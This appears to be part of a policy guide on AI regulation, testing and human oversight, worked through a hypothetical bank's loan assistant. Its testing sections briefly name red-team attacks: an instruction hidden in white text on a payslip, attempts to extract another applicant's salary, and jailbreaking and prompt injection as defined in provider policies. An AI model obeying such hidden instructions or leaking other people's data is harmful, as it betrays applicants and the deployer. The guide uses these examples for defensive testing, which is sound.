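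EU member states may be able to demand more of deployers than Article 27 of the AI Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article about public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, whereas the Act fully harmonises providers' duties so that AI products can move freely between countries.

### Does human review take a system out of the high-risk class?

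Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a bank cannot keep its system out of the high-risk class by having an officer sign every decision. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, and adding a reviewer does not change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so the oversight cannot also be a reason to treat the system as low-risk.

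A provider may still use the way people work with an Annex III system as evidence that the system's task is limited enough for the exemption in Article 6(3). The exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk because they only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare for an assessment. It never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate such things as their finances, behaviour or reliability.

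Under the draft, tools that help applicants understand a credit form, or tell them how an answer may affect their chances, are not high-risk if they play no part in the credit assessment. The high-risk duties would therefore probably not cover the wrong answer about fixed-term income that the bank's loan-enquiry assistant gave.

It is harder to say whether the assistant's payslip summaries are exempt. The bank could call them preparatory, but the European Commission's draft would deny the exemption to a component that contributes to outputs that materially influence an individual case, and an income figure in a loan file may well do that. The bank also could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among several linked agents, because the draft treats components with a combined high-risk purpose as one system.

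Whether a credit-scoring system is high-risk also depends on the kind of loan. The draft counts mortgages and ordinary consumer credit as essential services but excludes special loans for leisure or travel. A scoring system that handles both mortgages and holiday loans is high-risk.

The draft could also affect providers of general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A usage policy that permits credit decisions after human review does not exclude that high-risk use. An AI assistant sold under such a policy could therefore be high-risk, which its provider may not expect.

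These readings are not settled. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* found no formal timetable. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

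### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for stand-alone systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

Legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that would help providers comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise and certify them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, counts only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development, so companies have few agreed benchmarks for adequate testing or oversight.

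The new dates also determine which older systems are exempt. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before its start date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Cooley explains that this grace period covers a whole type and model, so a provider may keep selling units of an unchanged product. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could avoid the new duties indefinitely. Generative systems may lose this protection sooner because providers often replace the underlying models, but it is unclear when a new model counts as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

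The amendments also weakened the duty of AI literacy, which applies to AI systems at every level of risk. Since February 2025, providers and deployers had been required to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The bank must therefore still do something to train its loan officers, even while the high-risk duties are on hold. If an officer misunderstands the assistant after a reasonable course, that alone does not prove a breach.

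### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Until December 2027, the EU's most important rule on human involvement in such decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

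An organisation may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The bank can therefore either involve a person before the decision, so that Article 22 does not apply, or rely on an exception and offer human review afterwards. The second option is cheaper but helps only applicants who ask for a review.

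Guidelines issued in 2018 by the EU's data-protection authorities require human oversight to be more than a token check. The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automatic results without any real influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. A recruiter who spends 2.4 seconds on each rejection would almost certainly fail this test.

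The Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her. SCHUFA gave her only general information about its method and argued that it only supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the agency would owe applicants no explanation and the lender would usually have none to give.

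The judgment makes it risky to rely on a final human signature. If the bank's officers almost always refuse applicants below a certain score, the score may legally count as the decision, even if an officer signs the letter. It is less clear how the ruling applies to generated text. A payslip summary does not recommend anything, but an officer may rely on its income figure as heavily as on a score.

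The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions on any lawful basis the new articles allow, not just under the three old exceptions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

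The new UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. In guidance on AI written under the old rule, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, said reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation, weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. Like the EU guidelines, this guidance describes how a reviewer should work but sets no minimum number of errors to catch.

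Both countries require an impact assessment if automated evaluation of people leads to significant decisions. A careful assessment would draw on test results, but neither country's rule on automated decisions requires testing the system.

### Federal agencies in the United States

The federal government has set detailed rules for its own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put a set of minimum practices in place. They must:

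- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor performance and possible harms after launch;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm;
- offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- consult users and the public.

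An agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, although its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

The memorandum requires the organisation that uses the system to test it, whereas the AI Act puts that duty on the provider. API customers cannot inspect the vendor's model or data, and the memorandum requires an agency in that position to test the system another way, for example by querying the service and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. The bank could do the same, but the memorandum does not apply to private companies.

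### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. The law would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and complete regular impact assessments. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The new law is much narrower and drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. A deployer must give notice when it uses automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer must explain it, let the person correct wrong data, and offer meaningful human review where that is commercially reasonable. A lender in Colorado must therefore be able to reconsider a refusal, but this law does not expressly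 require it to test its system before use.

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to it. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses must tell people in advance that they will use the technology, explain its role in the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

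These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the rules, a person is involved in the decision only if they:

1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

Real human review therefore takes a business outside the California rules on this technology, but would leave it inside the AI Act's high-risk class. A company that operates in both places could use the same reviewer for both laws. The Californian approach gives businesses a reason to pay for proper review, but also a reason to describe superficial review as proper. To tell the difference, the regulator would need evidence of how reviewers actually work.

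The rules encourage testing in one case. An employer does not have to offer job applicants an opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess their ability to do the job, and if the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The retailer would struggle to show that its CV tool meets these conditions without testing it. Separate California employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination claim.

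Much of this may not apply to banks, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. A bank's ordinary loan files will often be exempt.

### A stricter rule for health insurance

California sets stricter rules for health insurers deciding whether treatment is medically necessary. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

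The statute specifies who must review, what the reviewer must read and when the review must happen, among other points that the general laws leave open. The insurer must also periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes and revise the tool to improve accuracy. The statute does not stop a tool from approving care. Anthropic's policy similarly waives review for some wholly favourable decisions. A legislature can more easily be this specific about a single kind of decision, for which a licensed profession already exists, than about every use of AI.

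### The main duties compared

| Jurisdiction and rule | Duty | Testing | Oversight | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act, providers | Design high-risk systems that people can oversee | Required before launch, against metrics set in advance | Five abilities that the design must allow | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products |
| EU, AI Act, deployers | Follow instructions, monitor, keep logs, report; some must assess the impact on rights | No express duty before launch | Competent, trained people with authority and support | Same dates |
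| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Limit solely automated decisions with significant effects | No express duty | Meaningful involvement before the decision, or human intervention afterwards in the contract and consent cases | 25 May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Provide safeguards for significant automated decisions | No express duty | Human intervention on request | 5 February 2026 |
| US federal agencies, M-25-21 | Apply minimum practices to high-impact AI | Required before deployment | Trained operators, human oversight, appeals | Issued 3 April 2025; practices due by 3 April 2026 |
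| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Give notice, explain adverse outcomes, correct data | No express duty | Human review after an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |
| California, privacy rules | Give notice, explain, offer an opt-out | Needed in practice for the hiring exception | Qualifying human involvement takes the decision outside the rules | 1 January 2026; existing users comply by 1 January 2027 |
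| California, SB 1120 | Keep medical-necessity refusals with clinicians | Periodic review of performance | A licensed, competent professional decides | 1 January 2025 |

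## What can testing before deployment show?

Microsoft requires its customers to test their applications, and the US government requires its agencies to test high-impact AI, but neither specifies how many cases to try or what score is good enough. The bank has to decide both for its own assistant. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

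A sound test finds common faults with little effort and gives an upper limit for how often they occur. It gives much less assurance about rare faults, and almost none about situations the test cases don't cover.

### Planning the test

The bank should begin by writing down what the assistant is for and what it must not do. *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), lists what such a statement should contain, including the intended users, the permitted data, the decisions the output will influence, the forbidden actions and the points at which a person takes over. The bank might write that its assistant answers questions about personal loans, summarises payslips and drafts letters. It might add that the assistant must not approve or refuse loans and must pass anyone who mentions financial hardship to an employee.

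Burugupalli and colleagues rate the risk of a use before taking any safeguards into account. They treat human review as a safeguard, which the organisation has to test along with everything else. Otherwise the bank could call a use low-risk because an officer checks the output, even though nobody has measured how many errors the officer catches.

Next, the bank lists the failures that would do harm and sets a pass mark for each. Lending officers and complaints staff should help write the list, because they know which mistakes hurt applicants.

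| Failure | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement about eligibility | Telling an applicant with fourteen months in a fixed-term job that her income does not count | None in 300 enquiries |
| Wrong figure in a summary | £2,300 for a payslip of £3,200 | None in 300 payslips |
| Disclosure of someone else's data | Quoting another applicant's salary | None in any attempt to extract it |
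| No answer to a question within its scope | "I don't have information on that" | At most 15 in 300 enquiries |

These pass marks are illustrations, but the bank should set its own before anyone sees a result, because a team that has spent six months on an assistant will be inclined to find reasons why a score of 94% is enough. The bank could also test its loan officers, whose work the assistant would replace, on the same cases and compare the error rates.

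The test cases should come from real inputs. The bank could draw enquiries at random from the past year and remove names and account numbers, but keep the spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences. Two officers use the rulebook to write the correct answer to each enquiry before they see the assistant's reply. The bank should hide some cases from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the assistant until it answers those questions correctly. A NIST programme withholds test data from AI models for a similar reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

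### Scoring, probing and piloting

People can mark 300 answers, but larger tests usually need an automated grader. Microsoft says in its 2026 documentation that it tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, on prepared sets of tasks such as summarising and comparing documents. Language models judged whether the answers were relevant and supported by the sources. Microsoft counted unsupported claims, missing citations and inconsistent answers to similar prompts as poor results.

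An automated grader makes mistakes too, so the bank should check it against people. Officers could mark 200 answers, including 50 in which they have planted an error, and compare their marks with the grader's. If the grader catches only 30 of the 50 planted errors, the assistant probably fails much more often than the grader's results suggest.

The bank then tries to make the assistant misbehave. NIST calls this "red-teaming" in the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The profile says that the results depend on the testers' background and expertise, and that ordinary users, specialists and AI systems can all take part. A lending officer might try a backdated employment contract, while a security specialist might hide an instruction in white text on a payslip. An AI system could generate hundreds of variations on both.

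Red-teaming can show that a fault exists but not how often it will occur in ordinary use. A specialist may extract a salary on the fortieth attempt, but most applicants will never try. The bank should therefore exclude red-teaming results from its failure rate.

A limited pilot comes next. The bank might offer the assistant to one website visitor in twenty for a month, with an employee approving each reply before the visitor sees it. The pilot can reveal problems that old enquiries cannot, such as visitors misunderstanding a correct answer or pasting in an entire bank statement. NIST notes that field tests with large groups of users can estimate how likely a harm is in real interactions. It also recommends obtaining participants' informed consent.

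After launch, the bank needs to test again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the lending rules. Rerunning the old cases shows whether a change has broken something that used to work. If the developers have already corrected the assistant on those cases, the bank needs new cases to get a fresh estimate of the failure rate.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the assistant answers all 300 eligibility questions correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the cases are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

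(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If an assistant passes all 300 cases in a test, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. An assistant that gave a wrong answer 1% of the time would still pass all 300 cases in about one of every twenty such tests.

A system that answers all 300 test cases correctly could still give 1,000 wrong answers in 100,000 uses. The true number may be far lower, but a test of this size can't show that.

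| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test cases without a failure. If an officer needs two minutes to mark each answer, 300 cases take ten hours and 30,000 take a thousand hours.

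A single wrong answer in 300 would raise the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The bank would need roughly 475 cases with no more than one failure to bring it back to 1%.

The same arithmetic applies to each group of applicants. If only 25 of the 300 enquiries concern fixed-term contracts, a perfect score on those 25 is still consistent with a failure rate of about 11% for these applicants. A bank worried about this group should add more such enquiries to the test and report the score on them separately.

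For rare but serious failures, restricting the assistant is often better than testing it more. If the assistant has no access to other applicants' files, the bank does not need to run 30,000 test cases to show that the assistant won't quote from them.

### Why real coverage is weaker

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test cases resemble real use, and often they do not. Suppose the assistant gets 40% of questions about fixed-term contracts wrong and everything else right. Only three of the 300 test cases concern such contracts, because the bank took its cases from existing customers' emails. The assistant has about a one-in-five chance of passing all 300. If it passes, and 15% of website visitors ask about fixed-term work, it will give wrong answers to 6% of all visitors, although the test seemed to rule out an error rate above 1%.

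Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on the statistics of AI tests, warn against confusing accuracy on a set of test questions with accuracy on the wider range of questions the set is meant to represent. They recommend statistical models that also estimate how difficult each question is. These models can estimate uncertainty better, but they cannot make up for the fixed-term cases that the bank left out.

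Cases may also be less independent than they look. If the bank rewrites each of 30 enquiries in ten ways, it has 300 prompts, but they may test only 30 pieces of knowledge. If the assistant's errors depend on the lending rule and not on the wording, the upper bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

Test results can also depend on how a question is worded and on chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the assistant gets a question wrong one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, and ten runs have about an 89% chance. Repeated runs help find unstable answers, but they don't count as new test cases.

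A weak grader raises the upper bound on the failure rate further. If it catches 60% of wrong answers, as in the example above, and finds no failures in 300 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. A grader can also reject good answers, so someone has to check the reported failures before the developers start correcting them.

Finally, the test shows how the assistant performed at the time it was tested. A new model version, a revised lending rule or a change in what customers ask can make the result out of date. If the provider offers a fixed version of the model, the bank can keep using it until it has tested the next one.

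### Testing agents

An agent that makes ten choices with five options each has nearly ten million possible sequences of actions, and one that can write any text into a form has many more. If each step in a twenty-step task independently succeeds 99% of the time, at least one step will fail in about 18% of runs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing that reliably covers such behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford.

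Checking only the end result misses cases where an agent reaches an acceptable result in an unacceptable way. The bank's agent, for example, might write a correct letter after opening a file it had no reason to read. Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. Burugupalli and colleagues describe agents that choose hospitals for a clinical trial. Even if one agent correctly extracts the trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves past enrolment, the final ranking will be misleading if no agent passes on the hospitals' current capacity.

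They therefore recommend testing the agent's whole path, including the sources it consulted, the tools it used and the points at which it should have asked a person. Testers should repeat runs and include hostile inputs. The risk rating should reflect everything the agent's passwords and network connections would let it do if a control failed, not just what its instructions tell it to do. If the bank's agent can send payments, the rating has to account for payments even if the bank asked the agent only for letters.

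The framework draws on 113 sources and interviews with 18 specialists. The paper applies it to four pharmaceutical tasks but does not show that organisations that use it have fewer failures, and it recommends that future work check whether different assessors reach the same conclusions. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, left agent tests out of its guide to good practice because they raise additional problems, such as how to set up the isolated environment in which the agent runs.

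### New York City's business chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners understand city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. When journalists asked it basic questions in March 2024, the chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024). All three answers were wrong, though there are rare exceptions for landlords.

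New York City left its chatbot online, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot*. The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

At a council hearing in October 2024, an official from New York City's technology office said he would have to ask colleagues what testing the city had done on its small business chatbot, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024). He said that upgrades had reduced the number of errors, but he had no figures. Auditors later received a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but it had too little detail to establish whether anyone had tested for wrong or inconsistent answers, according to the New York City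 Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025).

The city's policy required public applications to meet set criteria before launch. The criteria the auditors describe mostly concern speed and stability, such as an average page response of under three seconds. A chatbot could meet these criteria and still tell an employer to do something illegal.

The auditors tested the chatbot themselves and found it still gave inconsistent answers. It first replied that it had no information on a question about business waste, then gave a detailed answer when asked the identical question again. It failed to give a useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered when they moved "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors noted that such faults may most affect people with learning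 disabilities or speakers of English as a second language.

The city maintained that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, but it had calculated this from a count of recorded prompts instead of the number of questions people asked. Using the number of questions, the auditors put accuracy in August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 (71%) were dissatisfied. Unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating, so this figure may overstate the share of bad answers. The city preferred to divide the complaints by all prompts, which assumes that everyone who didn't leave a rating was satisfied.

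A small test would very probably have exposed the problem. The recount implies that the chatbot failed on at least 7.3% of questions, even after the upgrades. At that rate, a test of 40 representative questions would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Even without a random sample, an official who knew which rules businesses often break could have thought to ask about tips.

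The city took the chatbot down in early February 2026. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars.

### How many deployers test, and do the scores hold up?

It is hard to know how common New York's experience is, because providers' usage policies do not require customers to submit test results routinely and there is no obvious place to count them. Mitchell and colleagues' point about cost suggests that many deployers of agents test too little, but this is an argument, not a survey finding. In healthcare, a review cited by Burugupalli and colleagues found only seven eligible studies of AI agents, most of which were exploratory or used simulations.

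There is also no reliable way to convert a test score into a failure rate in use. NIST says that models' sensitivity to wording and the variety of settings they are used in probably widen the gap between test results and performance in use. It also notes that a model that passes a professional licensing exam may not be reliable in that profession. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

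The bank can at least check its own test against the pilot. If the assistant fails 1% of the prepared cases but 6% of enquiries in the pilot, the prepared cases are a poor guide, and the bank should replace them before it relies on another score.

### Which tests do providers allow?

Following this advice may conflict with another part of the customer's contract. OpenAI's developer guide recommends trying to break an application, but OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. The usage policy defines neither phrase. OpenAI allows model evaluation, benchmarking and product development, unless customers use the results to train a competing model. Running 300 loan enquiries is clearly permitted. Attacking the bank's own instructions is probably permitted too, since OpenAI recommends it, but a recommendation in a guide is weaker than an exemption in the policy.

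Anthropic's policy prohibits customers from intentionally bypassing the guardrails in its products without prior authorisation, and gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something that its safeguards should block. Another section of the policy allows security testing on systems that customers own or operate, but only as an exception to that section's rules on computer intrusion. The bank could argue that a hidden instruction in a payslip tests its own application and not Anthropic's guardrails, but the wording leaves enough doubt that the bank should ask Anthropic first.

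Microsoft resolves the conflict more clearly. Its code of conduct lets customers produce otherwise forbidden content to test its generative AI services if they follow separate rules on security testing and use the content only for internal evaluation and reporting. In those rules, Microsoft encourages testers to try to bypass an AI system's restrictions, including those in its standing instructions, as long as they stay within their own part of the cloud service. They may not access other people's data, run denial-of-service attacks or generate excessive automated traffic. They must report any vulnerability immediately and go no further than showing that it exists.

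| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary enquiries with known answers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hidden instructions aimed at the bank's own rules | Probably allowed | Unclear | Allowed within the testing rules |
| Attempts to defeat the model's built-in safeguards | Needs an invitation or approval | Needs prior authorisation | Allowed within the testing rules |

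Providers set these limits because an attacker and a conscientious tester may send the same prompt, and the provider cannot easily tell them apart. A tester mistaken for an attacker can lose access. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers, explains that OpenAI may block an individual user whose requests suggest dangerous biological or chemical activity, and that it cannot currently reverse such a block. After repeated violations, the whole organisation can lose access. Even a bank, which has no reason of its own to ask about pathogens, might send such questions if it uses a testing firm's ready-made set of hostile prompts.

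OpenAI (2026) has also opened a public programme that gives outside testers a legitimate way to report safety and abuse problems in its products. The programme concerns OpenAI's products, so it may not cover a weakness in the bank's assistant.

The bank can learn most of what it needs to know without special permission. It can count wrong answers about its lending rules, compare results for different groups, repeat questions to see whether the answers change, check summaries against payslips and run a supervised pilot. It can also test its access controls without involving the model, by checking whether the assistant's account can open another applicant's file. For hostile tests, JD Supra's *AI Testing* advises customers to check their contract and the provider's acceptable-use policy before running any testing tool, and to make sure the test will not disrupt the service. If the terms are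 unclear, the bank should get written permission from the provider that states the dates, accounts and kinds of prompt it covers.

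## What does human oversight involve in practice?

Even if a test on 300 enquiries found no errors, the bank's assistant could still be wrong about 1% of the time, or more often if customers start asking different questions. The bank relies on its staff to catch those errors, but an instruction to carry out "human review" doesn't specify how. Someone has to decide which outputs a reviewer sees and when, what evidence she has, how long she can take, whether she can reject an output, and what record is kept.

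### From a word to a list of tasks

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14, the AI Act's rule on human oversight. The guide dates from 10 December 2025, before the Act's 2026 amendments. AESIA lets the deployer choose how much the system may do alone, and expects the provider to build the controls each choice needs.

In AESIA's scheme, a person is always "in command" and bears ultimate responsibility for critical decisions. Staff either validate each action before it takes effect or review it afterwards, with the power to reverse it. AESIA calls the later review "human on the loop", a term other writers also use for watching a system live. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends validating each action, even at high volume, because reversing it later may not undo the harm.

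In one example of human oversight, a smart insulin pump proposes the next dose, and a doctor validates or adjusts it against the patient's blood values before the patient refills the pump. In another, a system proposes an amount of aid for a family, and an official checks the amount against the family's economic and social circumstances.

AESIA also wants a way to switch the system off immediately, whichever arrangement deployers choose, and says they may need a continuity plan to restore the process afterwards. For every case, the system should record both what the AI proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. A bank that stores only the final letter cannot tell how often its officers changed what the AI proposed.

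The bank might fill in the details like this for two of its assistant's jobs:

| Question | Refusal letters | Website answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A lending officer with authority to approve the loan | A trained employee on the enquiries desk |
| When? | Before the letter goes out | During the conversation, plus a daily sample |
| With what evidence? | The draft beside the payslip, the employment contract and the lending rule | The conversation and the rule the assistant looked up |
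| How much time? | Three minutes on average, more on request | One minute to respond to an alert |
| With what power? | Change the letter, reverse the refusal, ask a colleague | Take over, send a correction, switch the assistant off |
| What record? | Draft, final letter, reason, documents opened | Conversation, intervention, any correction |

The times are assumptions. AESIA sets no minimum time per case, so the bank has to measure how long a careful check takes.

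### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

A complete table does not guarantee that the officer can do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The officer's "reject" button would be one if the letters went to the printer at noon whatever she clicked.
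- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. An officer who sees the assistant's summary but not the payslip lacks this.
- **Self-control.** She can decide what to do and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the task. Some monitoring jobs are so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests suitable weight. A bonus for every file closed could weaken that wish.

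The first three conditions are also the paper's conditions for moral responsibility. Under those conditions, an officer who had no way of seeing the payslip is not morally responsible for passing the wrong figure, even if her name is on the letter.

The four conditions come from combining ideas in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, not from an experiment. A bank can use them to find out why a review is failing, but not to predict how many errors an officer will catch. Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness is a matter of degree and don't specify how much is enough in a given setting.

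Some measures that support one condition weaken another. Making reviewers explain their decisions may keep them attentive, but if only overrides require a report, a busy officer has a reason to let a doubtful letter through. The bank could also ask for a one-line reason for a random selection of approvals. Asking officers to form their own view before they see the AI's answer makes them less likely to anchor on it, but it takes longer, and Sterz and colleagues note that people accept a system less readily when it forces them to think first.

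Reliable systems can also weaken oversight. When an assistant is nearly always right, an officer has good reason to turn her attention to other work, and months without a bad consequence can produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Training with deliberately faulty outputs can help, as can better job design. Sterz and colleagues recommend varied work, some autonomy and feedback on results. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about reviewers' work and screens, makes a similar case. Satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, though designers may not be able to stop people with bad ones.

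### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can correct a wrong output, but she can also spoil a right one. Three numbers determine the result:

- *e* is the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong;
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches;
- *f* is the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes or rejects.

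Assume that she corrects every error she catches. She misses a share 1 − *d* of the wrong outputs, which leaves *e*(1 − *d*). Correct outputs make up 1 − *e* of the total, and she spoils a share *f* of them, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. Therefore:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose an officer catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs. These figures are illustrative. Over 10,000 outputs, she would have this effect:

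| | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors she misses | 200 | 40 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 190 | 198 |
| Wrong outputs after review | 390 (3.9%) | 238 (about 2.4%) |

The same officer improves the weaker system and more than doubles the error rate of the better one. Review breaks even when the errors it removes, *ed*, equal the errors it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for *e* gives:

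break-even error rate = *f* / (*d* + *f*) = 0.02 / 0.62 ≈ 3.2%

If all errors matter equally, this officer makes the results worse when the error rate is below 3.2%. Catching 90% of errors would lower that break-even point only to about 2.2%, while cutting her false overrides from 2% to 0.5% would lower it to about 0.8%. The bank could try to reduce false overrides by having a colleague confirm each override. At a 1% error rate, there are only 258 to confirm, which would take about 13 hours at three minutes each.

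The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm, though. Suppose that missing a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct letter, because the spoiled letter only causes a day's delay. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the harm without review is 100 × 10, or 1,000 units. With review, 40 missed refusals and 198 spoiled letters do 40 × 10 + 198, or 598 units of harm. Review is then well worth having, since it reduces harm whenever the AI's error rate is above about 0.3%. A bank therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before it can tell whether its reviewers help.

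The formula also treats the detection rate as fixed, but it may fall as the AI improves. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review capacity, Naito (2026) cites research finding that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. If the officer's detection rate fell to 30%, the break-even point would rise to about 6.3%.

### What happens when output outgrows reviewers' time

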